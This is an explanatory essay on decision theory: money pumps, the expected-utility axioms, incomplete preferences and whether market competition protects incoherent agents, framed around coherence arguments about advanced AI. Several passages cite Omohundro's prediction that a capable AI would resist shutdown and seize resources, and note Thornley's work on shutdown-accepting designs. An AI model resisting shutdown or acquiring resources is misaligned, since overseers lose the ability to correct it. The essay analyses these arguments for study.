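# Whether abundant resources let AI agents persist with incoherent preferences

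## Incoherent preferences, money pumps and the argument about AI

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose, especially when it is unsure what will result. On the standard account, expected utility theory, a rational agent acts as if it gave each possible outcome a number (its utility), weighted that number by the outcome's probability, and picked the option with the highest total. An agent has incoherent preferences when no utility function can represent them under this rule. Such an agent can accept a series of trades, each of which it likes, and end up with less than it started with.

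Since the late 2000s, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that incoherent preferences make an agent lose resources, so capable AI systems will shed them and come to behave as expected-utility maximizers. People worry about what else such systems might do. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, predicted that even a machine built only to play chess would, once powerful enough, resist attempts to turn it off and try to steal resources. But the argument assumes that the losses from incoherence are large enough to drive this change. That is less clear for an agent with plenty to spare and nobody trying to cheat it, which might keep losing a few cents now and then for as long as it exists.

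### The four axioms

A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In an example from the philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, leaving the umbrella at home is a 20% chance of staying dry and an 80% chance of getting wet. An agent strictly prefers prospect A to prospect B, written A ≻ B, when it ranks A higher. It weakly prefers A, written A ≽ B, when it ranks A at least as high. Expected utility theory places four conditions, or axioms, on these comparisons:

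1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Offered an apple or a pear, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. An agent that ranks apples above pears and pears above quinces also ranks apples above quinces.
3. Independence: if A ≻ B, then for any C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, a p chance of A (and otherwise C) beats a p chance of B (and otherwise C). An agent that prefers an apple to a pear also prefers a coin toss for an apple or nothing to a coin toss for a pear or nothing.
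4. Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse. An agent that likes apples best and quinces least will give up a sure pear for a very good chance of an apple, and will keep the pear if a quince is very likely.

Philosophers dispute the completeness axiom in particular, because an agent may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to be literate or for two more to reach the age of sixty (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015).

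John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. Such a result is called a representation theorem because it shows that numbers can represent a pattern of preferences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the construction behind the theorem with three holidays, which an agent ranks with Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that there is a ranking. Continuity ensures that the agent is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that lottery gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4 on a scale where Cardiff is 1 and Amsterdam is 0. Independence allows the lottery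 to replace Bangkok as a prize in any larger gamble. Every gamble therefore reduces to an overall chance of Cardiff rather than Amsterdam. That chance is the gamble's expected utility, and the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher one. The scale is arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, and the agent's choices would be the same.

Outside lotteries, nobody hands the agent its probabilities, and the theory uses its own degrees of belief. Bales writes the expected utility of an act *a* as

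$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} Cr(s)\,U(s_a)$$

where *s* runs over the possible states of the world, *Cr(s)* is the agent's degree of belief in each, and *U(s_a)* is the utility of what the act leads to in that state. None of this requires the agent to do the sum. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices one can describe as picking the option with the highest probability-weighted utility, whatever goes on inside it.

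The Allais paradox is a famous case of human preferences that no such description fits. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a version in which most people prefer 1 million dollars for certain to a 90% chance of 5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of 5 million to a 50% chance of 1 million. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the first preference requires U(1 million) > 0.9 × U(5 million). The second requires 0.5 × U(1 million) < 0.45 × U(5 million), which after doubling both sides is U(1 million) < 0.9 × U(5 million). No utility function can satisfy both. Together, the preferences violate the independence axiom, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a 50% chance of nothing mixed into each.

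### A money pump with fruit

So far, incoherence means only that an agent's preferences fail to fit some mathematics, which the agent might reasonably ignore. The money pump is meant to show that incoherence can also cost the agent money. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in 1955, crediting it to Norman Dalkey, and the name dates from the 1960s.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses the example of an agent that prefers apple to pear, pear to quince, and quince to apple. Suppose the agent starts with a quince and will pay one cent to swap any fruit for one it likes better.

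| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | quince | pear | 1 cent |
| 2 | pear | apple | 2 cents |
| 3 | apple | quince | 3 cents |

After three willing swaps, the agent holds a quince, as it did at the start, and is three cents poorer. Its preferences have not changed, so a trader can repeat the cycle, and a thousand rounds cost the agent 30 dollars. This cannot happen to an agent with a transitive ranking, because it will refuse to pay to exchange its top-ranked fruit for another.

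The example works only if the agent cares about money, has preferences strong enough that it would pay a cent to satisfy them, and considers each offer without looking ahead to later ones. AI Impacts meets the first condition by supposing that money buys fruit and that the agent prefers any fruit to none. A good money-pump argument cannot rely on the third. By the standard that Gustafsson (2022) sets in *Money-Pump Arguments*, an otherwise rational agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the decision problem in advance.

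### Exploited, exploitable and merely wasteful

An agent is exploitable if some series of trades would cause it a sure loss. It is exploited if someone actually offers those trades and profits. The agent in the fruit example is exploitable wherever it lives, but in a town where nobody sells quinces it may never lose a cent. (Usage varies here. Omohundro counts a system as exploited whenever it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values, whether or not anybody gains.)

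Losses can also occur without a trader to exploit the agent. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and energy. A choice or plan is called dominated if another available one was better by the agent's own standards. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. If apples are worth anything to her, she would have done better not to trade, however she values apples against oranges. A hospital administrator who could save more lives on the same budget is in a similar position.

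The definition says "by the agent's own standards" because whether a series of trades leaves the agent worse off depends on what it wants. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back has spent money and ended up where they began, but as Katja Grace (2021) observes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the airline has not pumped them, because they wanted a trip to Paris. Perhaps the agent swapping fruit likewise wanted a pear at noon, an apple at one o'clock and a quince at two. With enough freedom to interpret preferences this way, some utility function will fit any behavior. Grace's answer is that coherence depends on the preferences an agent really has, not on whether an outsider can invent preferences that fit its behavior. If the agent simply wants fruit and money and compares them inconsistently, it is losing money for nothing.

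Incoherence also differs from inefficiency, though the two often occur together. An agent is inefficient if it wastes output and incoherent if its preferences conflict. A baker who wants only to sell as much bread as possible, but uses a badly insulated oven out of habit, has coherent preferences and is inefficient. The fruit agent in the town without quinces is incoherent but wastes nothing. Grace describes a company that cycles through three chief executives who evaluate everything differently, so it expands into textiles one week and cuts whatever lies outside its central business the next. In this case, the conflict causes the waste. But neither waste nor sound finances are enough to establish whether an organization's preferences conflict.

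### The argument about AI

Omohundro's version of the argument starts from the representation theorem. He told an audience of AI researchers in 2008 that an agent either behaves as if it maximizes expected utility or is open to exploitation, and that several pressures push it toward the first. Adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take its money. Competing species exploit one another's weaknesses in a similar way, and natural selection then tends to remove those weaknesses. Both pressures act only on weaknesses that some competitor is exploiting. Omohundro thought a self-improving AI, which can examine and alter its own structure, would go further. It would consider every possible vulnerability and have an incentive to eliminate them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". The limit of this process is a rational economic agent. The abstract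 of the paper behind the talk, *The basic AI drives* (2008), is slightly more cautious and predicts that such systems will strive for their actions to approximate rational economic behavior.

Yudkowsky relies more on the mathematics. He points to a large family of "coherence theorems", each of which, on his reading, links a way of avoiding self-defeating behavior to some part of the expected-utility framework. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* states the general claim that an agent whose behavior fits no consistent ordering "must be executing dominated strategies". Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) rejects this reading. Yudkowsky concludes that if people cannot see an advanced machine intelligence running in circles, they should by default expect it to look at least approximately like an expected-utility maximizer. He concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too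 much computation to achieve, but replies that humans would not be able to spot a powerful machine's remaining mistakes, so it would still look coherent to them.

Bales reconstructs this line of thought with two main premises: agents that violate the axioms are exploitable, and advanced AI will not be exploitable. The second packs a lot into a few words. An agent could be exploitable and never meet an exploiter, or lose so little that neither it nor anyone else minds. Unpacking it, and making room for losses that nobody profits from, gives an argument with four premises:

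1. Incoherent preferences make an agent exploitable or lead it to dominated choices.
2. Such an agent will actually lose by it.
3. The losses are large enough to matter to the agent.
4. Something corrects or replaces agents that lose in this way.

If all four hold for capable AI systems, those systems will come to behave as expected-utility maximizers.

Money pumps and coherence theorems bear on premise 1. Premise 2 moves from what could happen to what does happen, and Omohundro's adversaries and his driver illustrate two ways it could be true. Premise 3 is easy to overlook because money-pump stories tend to continue until the victim is broke. AI Impacts makes this premise explicit, saying that the threat of loss can change an agent only if the realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to make the problem a priority.

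Premise 4 needs a mechanism, and Grace, who was also the primary author of the AI Impacts page, names three. The agent may reform its own preferences, its makers (or whatever process produces it) may make it more coherent, or coherent rivals may outcompete it. Each has its own requirements. To reform itself, an agent must be able to detect the conflict and change its preferences. Detection could be hard if the conflict is a logical relation spread across all its preferences. The agent must also draw the right conclusion. AI Impacts raises the odd possibility that an agent might instead infer that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that were each good.

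An agent's wealth has no bearing on premise 1, since a billionaire with the fruit cycle is as exploitable as a beggar with it. Wealth does bear on premises 2 to 4, which concern the agent's circumstances. An agent with plenty of money can turn down trades that a desperate one would have to consider, although its wealth also attracts people offering trades. Three cents is 3% of a one-dollar budget and three billionths of one percent of a billion-dollar budget, but the agent with a billion dollars probably makes many more decisions. Whether the incoherence gets corrected depends largely on slack, meaning the resources an agent holds beyond what it needs to keep going (organization theorists use the word for what an organization has left after paying enough to keep its members and backers taking part). With enough slack, an agent can absorb the losses from its incoherence indefinitely, and neither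 it nor its makers have a pressing reason to look for the fault, although the same slack could fund the repair.

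## Which incoherent preferences can be exploited

Thornley examined the theorems that people cite to show that every agent that is not an expected-utility maximizer is liable to make dominated choices, and found that none of them shows this. Such a theorem would make premise 1 easy to defend. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links the four axioms to expected utility but does not address losses. Dutch book arguments concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It states that an agent's policy is not strictly dominated by any other policy if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a nonzero probability. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is half of what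 a defense of premise 1 needs to establish.

That leaves money pumps, which need assumptions of their own. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a pump, or something close to one, for each axiom. It begins with cyclic preferences, then covers completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The arguments for the last three axioms all rely on completeness. If the pump for completeness fails, those arguments fail too, but the pumps against cycles and against the Allais preferences survive because they don't need completeness.

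### Cycles and foresight

The fruit agent, whose preferences run in a circle, lost its three cents because it considered each offer by itself. Suppose instead that it knows all the offers in advance and uses backward induction, which means reasoning backwards from the last offer. It starts with an apple. A trader will offer it a quince in return for the apple, then a pear in return for the quince, then an apple in return for the pear and one cent. The agent would accept the last offer, since it prefers an apple to a pear even after paying a cent. Accepting the pear would therefore leave it with an apple and one cent less, and it prefers the quince to that. So it takes the quince, refuses the pear and pays nothing.

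The trader can get around this by asking for the money first. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the agent again holds an apple, and the trader makes up to three offers:

1. Pay one cent, keep the apple and end the dealings.
2. If the agent declines, swap the apple for a pear.
3. If it declines again, swap the apple for a quince.

At the third offer, the agent would take the quince. It prefers the pear to the quince, so it would take the pear at the second offer. At the first offer, it would rather pay a cent and have the apple than end up with the pear. It therefore pays for an apple it could have kept for free by refusing every offer, even though it knew all the offers in advance. If a one-cent difference never changes which fruit it prefers, a longer version of this money pump costs it more than a million dollars.

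Older money pumps against agents with foresight had the weakness of assuming that an agent would keep trusting its own future rationality even after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* avoids this assumption with the Upfront Money Pump, in which the move that backward induction recommends always ends the dealings.

Preferences can also be exploitable without forming a full cycle. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who likes three lumps of sugar better than one, but is indifferent between one and two, and between two and three, because those differences are too small to taste. A café could pay the drinker a cent to go from three lumps to two and another cent to go from two to one, then charge five cents to go back to three. If the better taste is worth five cents to the drinker, they end up with the same coffee and three cents less. The small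 payments turn the drinker's preferences into a full cycle, and the Upfront Money Pump then works on drinkers who plan ahead.

### Options that the agent cannot compare

An agent violates completeness when it has a preferential gap between two options, meaning that it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Small improvements distinguish a gap from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an eleventh. In Thornley's example, someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. No utility function fits this, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg plus a dollar. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* makes the same point with the example of somebody who prefers pepperoni pizza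 to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them.

Call the egg A, the egg with a dollar less A-minus, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A-minus but can't compare either with B. It starts with A, and it may swap A for B and then B for A-minus, since neither swap gives up something it prefers to what it gets. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with the same egg and a dollar less.

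But its preferences don't force it to make both trades. Thornley suggests that an agent that has turned down an option should never choose anything worse than that option. An agent with this rule can still swap the egg for the album. It has then turned down A, so it refuses A-minus and keeps the album. It loses nothing by refusing, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

The rule can make an agent act against its preferences if the agent lacks foresight. Suppose the agent passes up A and must then choose between B, which is worse than A, and C, which is worse than B. The rule forbids B because the agent passed up A, so the agent must take C even though it prefers B. If strict preference is transitive, A is also better than C. An agent with foresight would then have seen that both later options were worse than A, and would have taken A.

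Gustafsson agrees that the two-swap pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the trader may end up with an egg in place of an album. His own pump for completeness is meant to force the loss. The agent holds the egg and receives up to four offers, each made only if it declines the one before: pay one dollar to end the dealings, pay two dollars to end them, swap the egg for the album, and swap the egg for the album less a dollar. It could accept or decline the fourth offer. Gustafsson argues that it should therefore accept the third, as a precaution against ending up with the album less a dollar. Its choice at the second offer is then between the album and the egg less two dollars, and it could choose either. So it should pay the one dollar at the first offer, as a precaution against losing two.

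This only works on an agent that cannot rely on itself. An agent that follows Thornley's rule knows that it won't pay two dollars after refusing to pay one, and that it won't accept the album less a dollar after refusing the album. It can turn down the first offer safely. Gustafsson's answer is that options the agent has already passed up are sunk costs, which should not affect what it does next, so there would be nothing irrational about breaking the rule. He may be right about that. But his subject is what rationality requires, while premise 1 concerns what an agent will lose, and an agent that does keep the rule won't lose the dollar, whether or not it was obliged to keep it. (Bales suspects that the pump for completeness does succeed when the aim is to model how AI systems behave, though he leaves the matter open.)

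Yudkowsky replied to Thornley in the comments that whenever an agent cannot compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money-pump cycle, and the agent, having no preference, would presumably not object. He argued that this, together with the complete class theorem, yields the coherence theorem that Thornley says does not exist. But an agent with Thornley's rule does object to a swap that the pump needs, because that swap would leave it with something worse than it has already turned down.

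In a harder case from the same discussion, an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. It picks C over A, pays a cent to trade C for B, then pays another to trade B for A, which it could have had at the start. Strict preference is not transitive here, so the argument that the rule never conflicts with the agent's preferences does not apply. Thornley answers that the agent can foresee that picking C leads to A minus two cents, so it picks A.

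Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result that covers this case. The result concerns an agent that discards the available plans its preferences rule out, then picks any remaining plan that no other remaining plan dominated earlier. This rule refines one from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, who argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, only free of cycles that contain a strict preference. Petersen shows that if an agent's preferences meet that condition and it uses the rule with backward induction, it never follows a dominated plan, even when chance events intervene. The guarantee is weaker for an agent that doesn't look ahead at all. No series of offers can force it into a sure loss, but it may still incur one.

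A commenter on Petersen's article objects that such an agent settles on a plan at the start and from then on acts as though its preferences were complete. If the agent does end up behaving like an expected-utility maximizer, the argument about AI would reach its conclusion without anyone losing money. The objection matters to Petersen because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that accept shutdown. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will stop, but its preferences did not determine beforehand that it would choose the hay.

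Unforeseen options complicate this, because passing up one option may later force the agent to choose between two others that it cannot compare. Petersen proves a limit on this. Suppose the options are sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. If there are no chance events and both preference and comparability are transitive, the agent's choice always stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. So some utility function may fit what the agent has done, but nobody could have worked out which one from its preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) draw on Thornley, Bales and Petersen to argue more broadly that rational agents need not maximize expected utility.

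### Preferences about risk

The Allais preferences can be exploited even without assuming completeness. Suppose someone with these preferences holds a ticket that pays nothing if a coin lands tails and gives a 90% chance of 5 million if it lands heads, which is a 45% chance of 5 million overall. A trader announces that if the coin lands heads, he will offer a sure million in place of the 90% chance. The ticket holder knows they would accept, because they prefer the certainty, so their ticket is now equivalent to a 50% chance of 1 million. They like that less than the original 45% chance of 5 million, so they pay the trader a small fee not to make the offer. They could have kept the original ticket for free by turning down the million.

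Foresight is what catches them. A ticket holder who never thought about the later offer would see no reason to pay.

The independence axiom also rules out milder patterns, such as preferring one prize to another but becoming indifferent once each has the same chance of being replaced by a third. Gustafsson has an argument against these too, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

Continuity has weaker support than the other axioms. It fails for someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second candy bar. Bales considers what a trader could do with such preferences. The agent will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of the worst outcome, and the same to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without end, so the price stays fixed while the benefit shrinks towards nothing. This is not a sure loss, because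 each penny buys a slightly smaller chance of the worst outcome. Bales calls it quasi-exploitation. Gustafsson, who devised the argument, presents it as almost a money pump, and allows that a ban on such payments may be less plausible than a ban on sure losses.

Bales also doubts that advanced AI would avoid quasi-exploitation. A system built to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay some fixed price to avoid any chance of it. Con artists could try to profit by promising infinite value for 100 pounds. But the system would have to consider whether they might be lying and whether spending the 100 pounds elsewhere would do more for wellbeing.

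### Sticking to a plan

The fruit agent and the Allais ticket holder can defend themselves with what philosophers call resolute choice. They can decide at the outset to refuse every offer and stick to that plan even when they would prefer to depart from it. The fruit agent then keeps its apple, the ticket holder keeps the ticket, and neither pays anything. But the fruit agent has to turn down the quince although it prefers quinces to apples, and if the coin lands heads, the ticket holder has to turn down a sure million dollars for a gamble they like less.

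Gustafsson examines six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. An agent that overrides its preferences is choosing against everything it cares about at that moment. An agent that changes its preferences to suit the plan escapes the pump only by giving up the preferences the pump was meant to discredit. An agent that binds itself in advance is using an option that the original problem did not include and that may cost money. These are objections to calling the agent rational, but a program with a cheap way to bind itself could still keep its money if it foresaw the offers.

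Thornley's rule is no substitute here, because it can forbid every option the agent has. Suppose the fruit agent has traded its apple for a quince and the quince for a pear, and the trader now offers an apple in exchange for the pear and a cent. The rule forbids the trade, because an apple less a cent is worse than the apple the agent gave up. It also forbids keeping the pear, which is also worse than that apple.

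### Which violations remain exploitable

| Preferences | Can offers known in advance force a sure loss? | What prevents the loss | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles, including near-cycles with some indifference | Yes | Sticking to a plan | Turning down options the agent prefers at the time |
| Allais preferences | Yes | Sticking to a plan | Turning down a sure million the agent prefers at the time |
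| Preferential gaps, without cycles | No, if the agent keeps the rule | Never choosing anything worse than an option already passed up | Memory and foresight |
| Continuity violations alone | No | Nothing needed | Nothing |

Premise 1 is therefore true of agents with cyclic or Allais preferences, unless they can commit to future choices in advance, but it is not true of all agents that do not maximize expected utility. An agent that violates the axioms only because it cannot compare some options does not need to be rich to stay that way, since following the rule requires only some memory and calculation. Wealth matters for agents with cyclic or Allais preferences, and how much they lose depends on whether anyone makes them offers that exploit those preferences.

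## Whether anyone exploits them: adversaries and competitive markets

Immunity to exploitation benefits an agent only if someone would otherwise try to exploit it. The fruit agent, for example, loses nothing until someone offers to trade it a pear. According to Bales, exploitation requires other agents who know the preferences, want to take advantage of them, and are able to. If an AI system has cyclic preferences involving a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them.

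These conditions can fail even in a harsh environment. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when each member's ranking is transitive. For example, a three-member board has cyclic preferences if Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Companies vote this way despite fierce competition, so Bales infers that being exploitable does them little harm, or that majority voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. The first explanation seems plausible, because an outsider who wanted to exploit the board would have to find out how its members rank the plans, be in a position to supply all three, and get the board to reopen the question several times in the right order.

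An adversary can still do more damage than bad luck. Ordinary events will trigger only some of an agent's inconsistencies, whereas an adversary can look for the most damaging one and design trades around it, which may be easier with a copy of an AI system's source code. That seems to favor removing every inconsistency. Bales replies that people mostly take advantage of one another by other means. Exploitative employers rely on economic power, fraudsters on false information, shrewd investors on knowing more about the stock market, and nations on the threat of force. All of these work on victims with coherent preferences, so an exploiter whose money pump fails can try one of them instead.

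How much exploiters can get through an agent's incoherence depends partly on whether they have to compete with each other.

### Rival exploiters

In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) imagines someone who would pay 10 million dollars for an apple because they think eating it will save their life. In a competitive market the mistake costs them nothing, because sellers charge everyone the same price. But if they think only one farm's apples will save them, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge them a fortune.

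Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a theorem along these lines. In competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces her endowment, meaning the goods she started with. (They call such a series a Dutch book, which economists use as another name for a money pump.)

Laibson illustrates the theorem with a consumer who has 3 units of consumption for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. Call it food. She is present-biased, which means that she gives extra weight to whatever day it is now. Her utility on day 1 is

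$$U_1 = \ln c_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln c_2 + \ln c_3\right)$$

where $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the amounts she eats on each day. Days 2 and 3 count equally here, so on day 1 she wants to split the remaining food evenly between them. Once day 2 arrives, though, it counts in full and day 3 counts half. She is also naive, in that she doesn't see this change coming.

Suppose she trades with a single arbitrageur. On day 1 he offers her 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units for her 3, 2 and 1. She finds this just as good and accepts, and he keeps 0.17 units. On day 2 she wants more for that day, so he offers her 1.84 units now and 0.92 tomorrow for the 1.46 and 1.46 she holds. She accepts again, and he keeps another 0.16. She now has less food for every day than she started with and has lost almost 6% of the total.

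If a second arbitrageur enters on day 1, he can offer her 2.95, 1.475 and 1.475, which is more food every day than the first offer and still leaves him 0.1 units. The first arbitrageur can then offer 2.98, 1.49 and 1.49 and keep 0.04. They have a reason to keep outbidding each other until the offer reaches 3, 1.5 and 1.5, when neither makes anything. On day 2, the same competition gets her 2 units for that day and 1 for the next.

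| Food for days 1, 2 and 3 | One arbitrageur | Competing arbitrageurs |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

With competition, she trades her way back to exactly what she started with. Her preferences conflict as much as they did before, but nobody could tell from what she has left. Laibson and Yariv's result undermines an argument economists sometimes make, that the preferences that lead to money pumps must be rare because money pumps are rare in practice. Competition would prevent the losses even if such preferences were common. For the same reason, an AI system's preferences may be incoherent even if it never loses money to a money pump in a competitive market.

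The theorem allows consumers to have any beliefs about their own future behavior, but it requires their preferences to be time-separable. This means that utility is a sum of separate amounts for each period, so a large dinner yesterday doesn't change how much the consumer wants one today. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* reaches a similar result by restricting how tastes may change instead. If prices never changed, no restriction would be necessary, because every trade would swap goods of equal market value, and a series of such trades could not leave anyone with less of everything.

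The fruit agent's cycle is a different kind of conflict, but rival fruit sellers would still have reason to undercut each other. If one charges a cent per swap, another can charge half a cent, until the fee only covers the cost of handling the fruit. If handling costs a tenth of a cent, a thousand rounds would cost the agent 3 dollars instead of 30, and no seller would make a profit. This is only an analogy with the theorem, and it may break down. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* cites work by Gabrieli and Ghosal showing that a competitive equilibrium can fail to exist when preferences over time are intransitive. Rivals would also hinder the Upfront Money Pump, where the agent pays a cent to end the dealings, because one trader can't promise to end them if another is ready to continue.

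### Losses that competition allows

Competition protects the naive consumer less well when there are transaction costs. In *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that money pumps then become plausible, but only for agents with wrong beliefs about their own future behavior. If each trade in the example costs 0.05 units, the consumer still makes both trades and ends up 0.1 units poorer, although no arbitrageur gains. If she had known on day 1 that she would reverse the trade on day 2, she would not have made it. That foresight would protect her even from the monopolist, but foresight alone doesn't protect an agent with cyclic preferences.

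The theorem also doesn't guarantee that she trades well. Laibson gives a second example in which she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units and trades at competitive prices. She again ends up with 3, 2 and 1, having moved half a unit from day 3 to day 1. By her preferences on each of the three days, what she started with was better. Foresight doesn't help here unless she can bind herself, because on day 2 she would undo any better plan she had made on day 1.

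Firms that sell long-term contracts can do more harm. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, describe a credit market in which borrowers underestimate their own present bias and competition drives lenders' profits to zero. Lenders offer a choice of repayment schedules, including a cheap-looking one that requires early repayment. The borrower expects to choose that one, but when the time comes she pays extra to delay. Because she expected to repay early, she underestimated the cost of the loan, and under mild conditions she also borrowed too much. This happens even if she misjudges her bias only slightly, since lenders can set the terms so that she only just prefers to delay. If she knew her bias exactly, competing lenders would offer her a contract that committed her to the schedule she wanted.

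In some markets, a firm's ignorance of a customer's preferences doesn't protect the customer. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) find in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* that the welfare loss from naive present bias vanishes as contracts get longer, whether consumers or firms have the bargaining power. But the loss doesn't vanish if firms don't know how present-biased the consumers are, or if they can't offer exclusive contracts. Bales is right that an exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, but a competing firm may also need to know them to offer the agent a good contract.

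Competition is also a poor defense against the exploitation that Bales considers more common, which relies on what the victim doesn't know. Laibson found a $30 printer whose ink would cost $2,400 over four years of printing 500 pages a month. In a survey he cites, only 3% of printer buyers said they had known the price of ink per page when they bought the printer. Laibson uses the example of a bank to explain why an honest competitor might fail to win such customers by telling them the truth.

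Suppose an account costs the bank 100 dollars a year to run, and 60% of customers pay 50 dollars a year in fees they didn't expect. Competition pushes the price of opening an account down to 70 dollars. Customers who know about the fees can avoid them with 5 dollars' worth of effort, so the account costs them 75 dollars. A bank with no hidden fees would have to charge 100 dollars. If it teaches a competitor's customers about the fees, they will stay where they are and avoid the fees.

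The 70-dollar price returns the fee income to customers as a group, but Heidhues and colleagues point out that competition doesn't always do this. If the unexpected fees were 200 dollars, competition would push the price down to minus 20, and the bank would be paying people to open accounts. People with no use for an account would open one just to collect the money. To keep them away, banks would stop lowering the price at around zero and keep about 20 dollars of profit per account, however many rivals they had.

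Competition also depends on customers shopping around. In *Procrastination Markets*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2021) model consumers who put off switching to a better provider. These consumers also have little interest in starting with the best deal available, because they wrongly expect to find an even better one later. Firms therefore have little reason to lower their prices, either to win customers at first or to get them to switch later.

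### Whether markets take wealth from mistaken traders

Even without a money pump, a market might gradually shift wealth from agents who make mistakes to agents who don't. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace this idea to economists of the 1950s and 1960s, including Milton Friedman, who also applied it to firms. Most of the research on it concerns something other than incoherence, so it supports the argument about AI less than it seems to. The mistaken traders in these models usually maximize expected utility but are wrong about the world, for instance about how fast the economy will grow. The models compare beliefs, saving and risk-taking, and we can learn little from them about preferences that run in a cycle.

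Repeated bets on a fair coin show how traders with accurate beliefs can win. Suppose two traders bet on every toss and reinvest everything. Both have logarithmic utility, so each divides their wealth between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. One correctly believes that heads has a 50% chance, and the other believes it has a 60% chance. Each head multiplies the second trader's wealth, relative to the first's, by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A head and a tail together multiply it by 0.96, so the mistaken trader's relative wealth typically halves about every 34 tosses.

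*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) showed that accurate predictors prosper most when traders choose their own savings and are equally patient. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this to a wide class of economies with complete markets, where traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event. Traders give up goods in futures they consider unlikely in exchange for more in futures they expect, so those with wrong beliefs end up with little in the future that occurs. In these economies only beliefs and patience determine who survives, so a patient trader with slightly wrong beliefs may outlast an impatient one who is right.

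Small mistakes can survive for a long time. If the mistaken trader thinks heads has a 51% chance, a head and a tail together multiply their relative wealth by 0.9996, so it takes about 3,500 tosses to halve. With an error ten times as large, it would halve about a hundred times as fast. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) bounds how long a learner with an error of size ε can expect to keep more than half of the market. The bound is of order 1/ε² against a perfect Bayesian and rises to 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴ against some weaker learners. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) calibrated a model of investors who misjudge economic growth and found the selection process "excessively slow". In the same model, slight differences in investors' preferences can let a badly mistaken investor dominate the market.

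In other models, mistaken traders survive or even prosper. In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989) study noise traders, whose mistaken beliefs change unpredictably. These changes make prices risky, which deters rational investors from betting heavily against the noise traders, and the noise traders can earn higher expected returns than the rational investors. In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues find that noise traders who misjudge risk can come to hold most of the wealth with a probability close to one.

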